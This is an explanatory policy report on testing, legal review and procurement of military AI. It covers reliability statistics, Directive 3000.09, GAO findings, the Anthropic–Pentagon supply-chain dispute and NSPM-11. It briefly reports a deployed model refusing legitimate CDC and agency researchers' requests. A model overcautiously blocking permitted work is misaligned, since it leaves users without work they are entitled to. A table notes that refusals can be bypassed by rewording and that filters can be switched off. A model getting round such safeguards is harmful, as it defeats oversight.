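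Suppliers' secrecy also makes testing harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the US Air Force told the GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If testers do not know which images a company used for training, they cannot be sure that their test images are new to the software, and a high score may only reflect memorized images.

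Software updates make earlier test results less reliable. Retraining a neural network to recognize one more type of truck changes many of the numbers it uses to recognize everything else, so the network may become worse at telling a bus from a rocket launcher. An engineer who replaces a spring in a fuze, by contrast, can usually tell which other parts the change affects.

### How many trials are enough

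Simple statistics show how much testing a claim about reliability requires. Suppose a weapon succeeds in a trial with probability R. The chance that it succeeds in all of n independent trials is Rⁿ. Testers who want to show a reliability of at least R with confidence C need enough trials to make that chance no greater than 1 − C. If no trial fails, the number they need is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up to a whole number.

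To show with 95% confidence that a weapon is at least 99% reliable, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. A weapon that is less than 99% reliable would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Reliability to be shown, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
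| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many trials. A test range that runs ten trials a day would need a month to show 99% reliability and about ten months to show 99.9%. By the same formula, a company that has flown its drone 20 times without a failure has shown a reliability of only 86%, even if it advertises 99%.

Testers must decide before they start how many failures they will accept. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 when one fails, they give a bad weapon a second chance to pass. This raises the chance that a weapon with exactly 99% reliability passes from 5% to about 7.6%.

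A good weapon can easily fail a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. If its true reliability is 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Manufacturers therefore need either a weapon that is much better than the requirement or a longer test that allows some failures. They have a legitimate reason to complain about small tests with strict pass marks, but they also have an incentive to ask for easier trials.

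It also matters whether a trial is one lookalike or one mission. In the invented example of the truck-hunting drone, the software mistook 1% of civilian lookalikes for targets. To show that the error rate is no higher than that, testers would have to present the drone with 299 lookalikes and see no mistakes. But a drone with a 1% error rate would still make one wrong attack every five missions over an area of 10 square kilometers. To show that it makes no more than one every fifty missions, testers would need about 3,000 lookalikes with no mistakes.

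The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which forces will use the weapon. Repeated trials on the same object may not be independent. Suppose testers fly the drone past 30 vans ten times each and it makes no mistakes. If the software always makes the same decision about the same van, the 300 results amount to only 30 independent trials, which support a reliability of about 90%.

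Unrepresentative trials can mislead even more. A drone might succeed 99.9% of the time in the desert where the army tests it, but 90% in towns. If half its missions are in towns, its overall reliability is about 95%, so it fails about 50 times as often as it did in the desert trials. More test flights in the desert would not reveal this.

The assumptions that tests represent the conditions of use and that failures are independent do not hold in combat. Conditions change as the war moves from one region or season to another, so the tests may not represent them. Failures are linked because all the drones run the same software and the enemy will repeat any trick that works. A reliability figure from a test range is therefore best read as a measure of performance in the conditions tested, and any estimate for combat depends on how closely those conditions match the ones in combat.

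Simulation can provide thousands of trials overnight, and the directive encourages it for testing software changes. But the results depend on how closely the simulator resembles the real world. If its artificial vans are cleaner and easier to recognize than real ones, 100,000 simulated successes will give false confidence. Testers can check the simulator by comparing its predictions with the results of a smaller number of real flights. They should choose the flights where they most expect the predictions to be wrong.

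### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The lawyers must consider domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.

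A typical review goes through these steps:

1. The lawyers establish what the weapon does, what targets it is for, where forces intend to use it and what operators can control.
2. They check whether a treaty bans it. A drone that lands beside a road and explodes when a person approaches may count as an anti-personnel mine, which most states have renounced.
3. They ask whether it causes injuries beyond what its military purpose requires. This usually depends on the warhead, so AI makes little difference.
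4. They ask whether forces can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. A weapon for which this is impossible is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful.
5. Parties to Additional Protocol I also ask whether it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
6. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as using it only at sea.

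For an autonomous weapon, the fourth step is the hardest. A lawyer reviewing an ordinary missile can ask how close it lands to where it was aimed. For a drone that hunts trucks, the lawyer also needs to know how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets in different surroundings, and what it does when it loses its radio link.

The lawyers reviewing a weapon need separate test results for the objects the law protects most strongly and for every kind of place where the armed force wants to use it. An average is not enough, because software that correctly identifies 99% of all vehicles may misidentify one in ten ambulances if ambulances were rare in the test.

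No rule of international law sets a maximum error rate. Unguided bombs also miss their targets, and that alone does not make them unlawful. The lawyers therefore have to judge whether a given error rate makes the weapon indiscriminate or only warrants restrictions on its use, and two careful lawyers could disagree about the same test results.

Approval means that forces can use the weapon lawfully in some circumstances, but a particular attack with it may still be unlawful. Lawyers might approve a drone because it works well against vehicle columns in open country, but a commander could still break the law by sending it into a crowded town. This is why the conditions attached to an approval matter, and they protect civilians only if the operator's instructions include them.

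The legal review of an autonomous weapon also covers some decisions that a commander would otherwise make during an attack. A commander using a guided missile verifies the target on the day of the attack, but an autonomous drone's software does part of this check by comparing sensor data with a description of the target. Lawyers have to examine that description in advance because, if it is too broad, the commander may have no later chance to correct it.

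Outsiders, including rival states, can rarely tell whether a weapon's legal review was thorough or even took place. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does not require states to publish their reviews, and most keep them secret to protect military information and legal advice. Britain has publicly described its procedure but does not publish its conclusions about individual weapons. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but studies have found standing review procedures in only a small minority of them.

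Secrecy also prevents lawyers from learning from one another. If several states published their reviews of the same drone, even with the technical details removed, lawyers might come to agree on what evidence is enough. States that already conduct reviews could share their methods without revealing how their weapons work.

### When a system changes after approval

A legal review and a test report describe one version of a weapon. After an update, officials have to work out how much of each still applies.

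Directive 3000.09 requires testing after every change to make sure critical safety features still work. Software tests must also identify any new "operating states", which are conditions the weapon can be in, such as searching, tracking, attacking or returning to base. Engineers keep a table that shows which state can follow which.

In the approved version of the link-loss drone, for example, losing the radio link might lead only to an attack on the target that the operator marked or to the end of the mission. An update that allows the drone to start searching after it loses the link adds a new path between existing operating states. Under the directive, changes to this table may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

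The director of operational test and evaluation decides how much additional testing a new operating state needs. For smaller changes, the directive encourages automated tests, which can run a new version through thousands of old missions and compare its results with the previous version's. These tests are quick and cheap, but they find failures only in situations in the test library.

A ministry that updates its software often can keep its approvals current by tying each one to a particular version. When a new version arrives, the ministry repeats the tests on protected objects such as ambulances and compares the error rates. It also checks whether the targets, surroundings or operating states have changed. If any of these has changed in a way that matters, lawyers review the weapon again, and units keep using the old version until the review is finished. This procedure works poorly for an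 urgent update that corrects a dangerous fault, because keeping the old version would then be riskier than installing the new one before review.

An approval can become outdated even if the software stays the same, because the enemy may start painting its trucks like delivery vans or the front may move from farmland into a city. The directive therefore requires each service to monitor changes in the operational environment as well as in the weapon. Software that kept learning in combat would be harder to control, because after its first mission it would no longer be the version that was approved. An armed force can avoid this by storing the new data and retraining the software between missions, when there is time to test it.

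### The GAO's survey of ten projects

The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, surveys ten AI projects, each from a different part of the Pentagon, and gives a rare view of how teams there handle these tasks. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, says the projects included target recognition for uncrewed naval craft and sensors that would help the Army's future XM30 fighting vehicle detect drones.

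Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The four negative answers are probably more worrying, because hardly any military system is without risk, and a team that has found a risk can measure and reduce it. But some of the projects were at an early stage, so these four teams may not have looked yet.

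Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Without monitoring, a military service would struggle to notice that an enemy had found a way to deceive its software, or that an update had made the software worse.

The answers date from June to August 2025, more than a year before publication, although the GAO updated its project descriptions until March 2026. The ten projects also cannot show how common such gaps are across the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026.

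The department measures these projects against six "tenets" of responsible AI, which include testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's work, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction, KJZZ reported. A team that ignores them therefore breaks no rule unless another policy makes them compulsory. Directive 3000.09 partly does this for weapons by requiring their AI to be consistent with the department's principles and the plan for implementing them.

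That plan is behind schedule. In April 2026, 29 of its 64 tasks were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council where parts of the department share their methods did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time.

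The Responsible AI Division should be helping the teams, but it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The vacancies affect testing directly because the division's tasks include building trust in AI through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Directive 3000.09 makes responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons.

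The GAO recommended that the office address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter covering its duties and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative told NPR that neither had been carried out by 22 October.

### Cuts to the test office and plans for new methods

Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, the office sets standards for realistic tests and data collection, and approves test plans for the largest programs and any others it oversees.

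In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed deployment. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The directive still requires the same tests after the cut, and the services still conduct the trials and have their own test organizations. But the central office has fewer people to read the plans, attend the trials and challenge the results. Oversight of cheap drones may weaken most, because a small office will probably concentrate on ships and aircraft that cost billions. Each service would then largely judge its own drones, which Congress wanted to avoid.

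NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. It also calls for a plan that includes a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. The director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had to submit standard test methods to two White House officials by 3 October 2026.

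Common methods would make results from different agencies easier to compare. But the public may never see them, because the memorandum allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate".

A weapon needs both reliability and robustness, so a new method would have to measure both. NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", which the 299 trials can establish. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions. No formula gives the number of trials needed to establish robustness, because testers cannot randomly sample conditions that nobody has foreseen. They have to search for failures deliberately, as the Marines did.

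### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons sets a ten-day limit for legal reviews and stops the services from repeating safety reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, it also requires officials to use test results that another part of the military or another federal agency has already accepted, if commanders face the same threat.

Reusing test results makes statistical sense. Suppose the Army and the Navy each test the same jammer about 150 times without a failure. Each service's results show a reliability of 98%, but combining them provides the 299 trials needed to show 99% without another week on the test range for either service.

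But the results can be combined only if both services tested the same version in similar conditions. An automatic gun that works well in a desert may behave differently near an airport or beside a harbor full of gulls and small boats. The memo allows a new safety review when a material change creates a new risk, so whether a weapon can be reviewed again for a new location depends on whether officials treat the location as such a change. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, which should make results easier to compare.

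Ten days may be enough for a legal review, because the period starts only once the lawyers have the information they need. Reviewing a simple radio jammer should not take longer. For a gun that identifies its own targets, the lawyers would have to ask for more trials if the test report gave only an average. The deadline is therefore reasonable only if they can declare the information incomplete without being pressured to approve the weapon.

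The memo creates some of that pressure. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that officials must treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. When they refuse a request, their signed explanation goes to the task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office.

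A corrected version followed on 5 November. Under it, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also drops a sentence that would have had a deputy general counsel help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not explain the changes. The task force is responsible for removing delays, so its legal adviser may find it awkward to send a review back for more work.

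### Speed and its costs

The case for fielding a weapon quickly is strongest at a base that drones attack every night. Troops there are already at risk because they have no defense, and a review that ignores this risk is incomplete. Delay is also a long-standing problem. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

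Hegseth applied the argument to military AI as a whole in a January speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of deterrence against China. Palantir sells software to the military, so it would benefit from faster purchases.

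Opponents of rushing reply that a weapon that fails in combat gives no advantage. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Troops have to know a system's limits to decide when to use it, and they learn those limits from tests and training. The Department of Defense argued similarly in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that removing uncertainty and hesitancy "enables us to move faster".

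Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that agencies had put the adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. The memo also covers counter-drone weapons at bases and infrastructure inside the United States. An automatic gun there that mistakes a light aircraft for a drone could kill civilians, and its stray rounds could hit houses.

The two sides could agree to decide each case by whether another month of testing is likely to prevent more harm than a month without the weapon would cause. At a base under nightly attack, a jammer that has passed its basic trials should probably go into service at once. At a depot in Ohio where drones have only taken photographs, waiting does less harm, and an error by an automatic gun could do more. A single deadline for every base and every kind of weapon does not account for this difference.

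Better organization could also save time without reducing the number of trials. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a GAO study that compared the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and use digital models of the product. The Pentagon's rules for its most expensive programs mostly did not require these practices. The department accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on continuous input from users, because it considered its existing policy sufficient.

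The counter-drone memo offers another compromise, an interim or time-limited approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. Troops get the weapon sooner, and its use in service can provide the missing evidence. This works only if someone collects the data and has the authority to withdraw the weapon if the results are poor.

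## Contract terms and suppliers' limits on military use

A company that supplies AI to an armed force may prohibit certain uses of its product. In 2026 such a restriction led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that develops the language model Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

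### How a supplier can restrict its model

| Method | How it restricts use | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract clause | The customer promises not to use the model for certain tasks | The supplier may not be able to see a breach, especially on a classified network |
| Training | The supplier trains the model to decline certain requests | Users may get around it by rewording a request |
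| Filters | A separate program checks requests and blocks some of them | Whoever runs the program can switch it off |
| Withdrawal | The supplier ends access or provides no new versions | The customer may keep using a copy it has already installed |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how training, monitoring and a usage policy applied to Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security agencies. The Pentagon began using the model in March 2025. Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

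Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. If an officer connected Claude Gov to a drone that picks its own targets, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor or the press.

The effect of a contractual limit also depends on how it defines the forbidden use. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare". That prohibition apparently did not stop the military from running Claude inside Maven during the war on Iran, because people approved the targets. Most rules for autonomous weapons likewise do not cover systems whose targets people approve.

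Technical safeguards can block legitimate work as well as misuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon later cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

### How a government can exclude or override a limit

A government can refuse to buy on the supplier's terms. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

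These words give the Pentagon a great deal of freedom. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. If it skipped the senior review for a weapon, it might violate the directive without breaking any law, so the supplier might have no contractual ground to object. The contract would also permit more, without being amended, if Congress or the Pentagon loosened the rules.

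The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor, or use a model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers can run such a model on the military's own computers and retrain it without asking the developer.

In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth threatened the company with two more forceful measures. Procurement law lets the defense secretary exclude a company as a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept national defense contracts and give them priority. The act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the exclusion treated it as a danger. No court has decided whether the act could force an AI developer to drop its usage restrictions.

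### From negotiation to designation

The restrictions did not worry the Pentagon at first. Its security agency granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The conflict began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

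Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be, and that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law does not address.

A separate episode worsened relations. After the US operation to capture Venezuela's president on 3 January, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one in Venezuela.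 Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

The rest happened quickly:

- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused publicly. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.
- **27 February.** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
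- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".
- **5 March.** The Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

The war on Iran began the day after Trump's order. The phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude in the war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company might sabotage its model during an operation.

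### The two lawsuits

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two laws that are challenged in different courts. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers similar acts by "any person", and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

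The California court blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's directive and the designation under the 2010 law on 26 March. But the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

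On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the 2010 law, which does not allow a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin also noted that the government's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. The memo's central claim was that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service. The government later dropped this claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

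On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority concluded that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude in the legal sense, even with good intentions, because it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever.

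*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency helped persuade them that it was.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion but not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking designation as a security threat.

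Her objection identifies a weakness in the majority's reasoning. Every AI developer shapes its model through training, so that ability alone cannot distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. The main difference is that Anthropic refused a contract term. If that refusal is enough, the Pentagon can use a supply-chain security law to punish a company for negotiating openly.

The courts also disagreed on why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the rejected contract term, while Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public statements. The government has a point that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment. But Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, which is strong evidence for Lin's view.

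### The position in early December

The FASCSA designation remains in force, but the California court's permanent injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law and the wider ban. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all activities involving the company.

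Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request was public by late November.

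On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the two restrictions Lin found were in dispute.

Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. Lin's order cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the company's Mythos model around April.

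### The terms that other suppliers accepted

Anthropic's competitors had already relaxed their policies on military work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses, and in February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Their contracts with the Pentagon are not fully public, so any comparison must rely on excerpts, company statements and press reports from early 2026.

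| Company | Accepts all lawful uses? | Known limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Yes | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google | Yes, reportedly | A statement that the models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, reportedly without a veto for Google |
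| xAI | Yes, reportedly | None made public |

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The limit in the excerpt it published applies only where other rules require human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause therefore seems to add little to the directive. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the law and policy in force when it was signed, so a looser directive would not weaken it. If so, the clause could matter more if the directive were loosened.

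OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with safeguards it runs itself. The cloud limit may restrict autonomous weapons more than the clause does, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data center. It would not prevent officers in a headquarters from using the model to recommend targets. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as a competitor he had an interest in saying so.

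### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

Three months after the designation, Trump turned some of the Pentagon's demands into general policy. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 orders national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can stop them from using an AI system that personnel depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

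This clause concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a supplier that keeps a remote switch could violate the clause even if it has never interfered with its product. The clause does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A written promise not to use a model for autonomous weapons gives the supplier no technical power over the model, so the clause does not clearly prohibit such promises.

Filters that block certain military requests could be a bigger problem, because a supplier that runs one can prevent the use of the system. OpenAI's cloud safeguards might therefore fit the clause less well than Anthropic's contractual limits on Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not enforce. A filter might still comply if the government approved it at the outset, but the text is ambiguous because the words on approval could apply to every kind of interference or only to modification. The White House's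 *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the broader reading, under which a supplier may interfere in any of these ways with prior approval.

The clause also leaves suppliers free to withhold the next version. An agency could keep its installed copy, but that copy would gradually fall behind competing models. NSPM-11 addresses this by directing agencies to speed up purchases of models from several vendors, which weakens each vendor's bargaining position.

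Another clause directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. Agencies may terminate for default, meaning the supplier failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The memorandum does not define a pattern or set a minimum number of incidents. One refusal to sign a contract should not be enough, but a company that rejected the same term in several negotiations could not be sure whether that counted as a pattern.

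Agencies may grant waivers of up to one year if they need the company for national security, such as for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence on threats. The agency head must personally report each waiver to the president's advisers on science and national security within 30 days. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver, and it does not require a report to Congress. A waiver would let the military keep using a model it could not quickly replace, as it kept using Claude during the phase-out.

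### Should the government or the supplier decide?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

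The uncertainty is a serious problem if a supplier can intervene during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's approval. Anthropic seems to have offered the exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but approving them would have given the company a part in urgent decisions.

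The argument is much weaker against a limit that both sides agree to before the sale. The government can reject the terms and buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Democratic control of the military does not require every company to sell it every product. Democratic control is also a weaker check when the executive decides in secret what is lawful and Congress has passed few relevant laws.

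Anthropic's case for its limits rests partly on what a developer knows about its model. The company trained Claude and has studied how it fails. The Pentagon also tests each version, but the Air Force told the GAO that suppliers often keep their data and methods secret. A developer that knows its model can't reliably tell a military truck from a civilian van has good reason not to sell it for a weapon that targets trucks.

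This reasoning covers only part of Anthropic's position. The company's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about rights, and it also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company is entitled to such values, but holding them does not make it a better judge than Congress of the powers of the state. The Pentagon may also know more than the developer about the battlefield, a weapon's other sensors and the danger of having no weapon.

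If a supplier limits the use of its model because the model is unreliable, test results should be able to end that limit. A contract could prohibit using the model in autonomous weapons until independent trials showed that it met an agreed error rate under agreed conditions. This would use the supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a permanent veto. It would not settle a disagreement over values, in which case the company could still decline the sale and the government could choose another supplier.

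### What contracts and statutes can each achieve

A contract can take effect within weeks and apply to a single version of a model. If engineers find that a model misreads thermal images, the supplier can prohibit its use for interpreting them in the next contract. A supplier can also put the same terms in its contracts with foreign armed forces, which a US law on Pentagon weapons would not bind.

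But a contractual limit applies only to the product it covers. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a competitor's model in the same targeting software, civilians gain nothing from Anthropic's refusal. A supplier usually has to rely on the customer to report how the model is used. Even if the supplier discovers a breach, US government contracts normally require it to keep working during a dispute, and its usual remedy is money rather than a court order to stop an operation. People a weapon might harm are not parties to the contract and generally cannot enforce it.

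A statute can bind the whole department, whichever company supplies the AI and even if the military builds its own. Congress can also require reports and withhold money, and an administration cannot remove the limit by changing suppliers or issuing a new directive. But statutes are slow to pass, as the unfinished defense bill for 2027 shows, and hard to change.

A statute would also change what suppliers' existing "any lawful use" contracts permit. If Congress prohibited a particular use of autonomous weapons, those contracts would stop permitting it without any new negotiation.

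## How security mandates decide which risks an AI institute studies

When a supplier claims that its model is too unreliable for weapons, a government needs someone with no stake in the sale to check the claim. Britain and the United States each have an AI institute that tests the most advanced models, often before their release. Both study how a model might help criminals, terrorists or hostile states build weapons or attack computer networks. Their published mandates do not mention testing the weapons and targeting software of their countries' armed forces.

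### From a mandate to a published test

Ministers rarely tell an institute which experiments to run. Their instructions affect its research through several practical steps:

1. Ministers name the threats that the institute should study, such as biological weapons.
2. Managers divide the budget among those threats and hire people who understand them, in this case biologists.
3. The biologists obtain security clearances, so that they can read secret intelligence about the threat, and developers give them access to new models.
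4. They build tests, for example a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses.
5. Officials decide which results to publish and which to share only with allies.

An AI institute with many biologists on staff will probably notice early when AI gets better at biology, and its warnings give ministers a reason to spend more on biology. But research on targeting software may not happen even if nobody forbids it. If ministers do not name the software as a threat, nobody hires a specialist in it or asks the armed forces for a copy.

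British spending in 2026 fits this pattern. In October the government promised another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It said it needed the money to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

Getting access is probably the hardest step in studying military software. The UK institute receives new models under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. To examine targeting software, it would need a separate agreement with the Ministry of Defence or a contractor, and it has no legal power to demand one.

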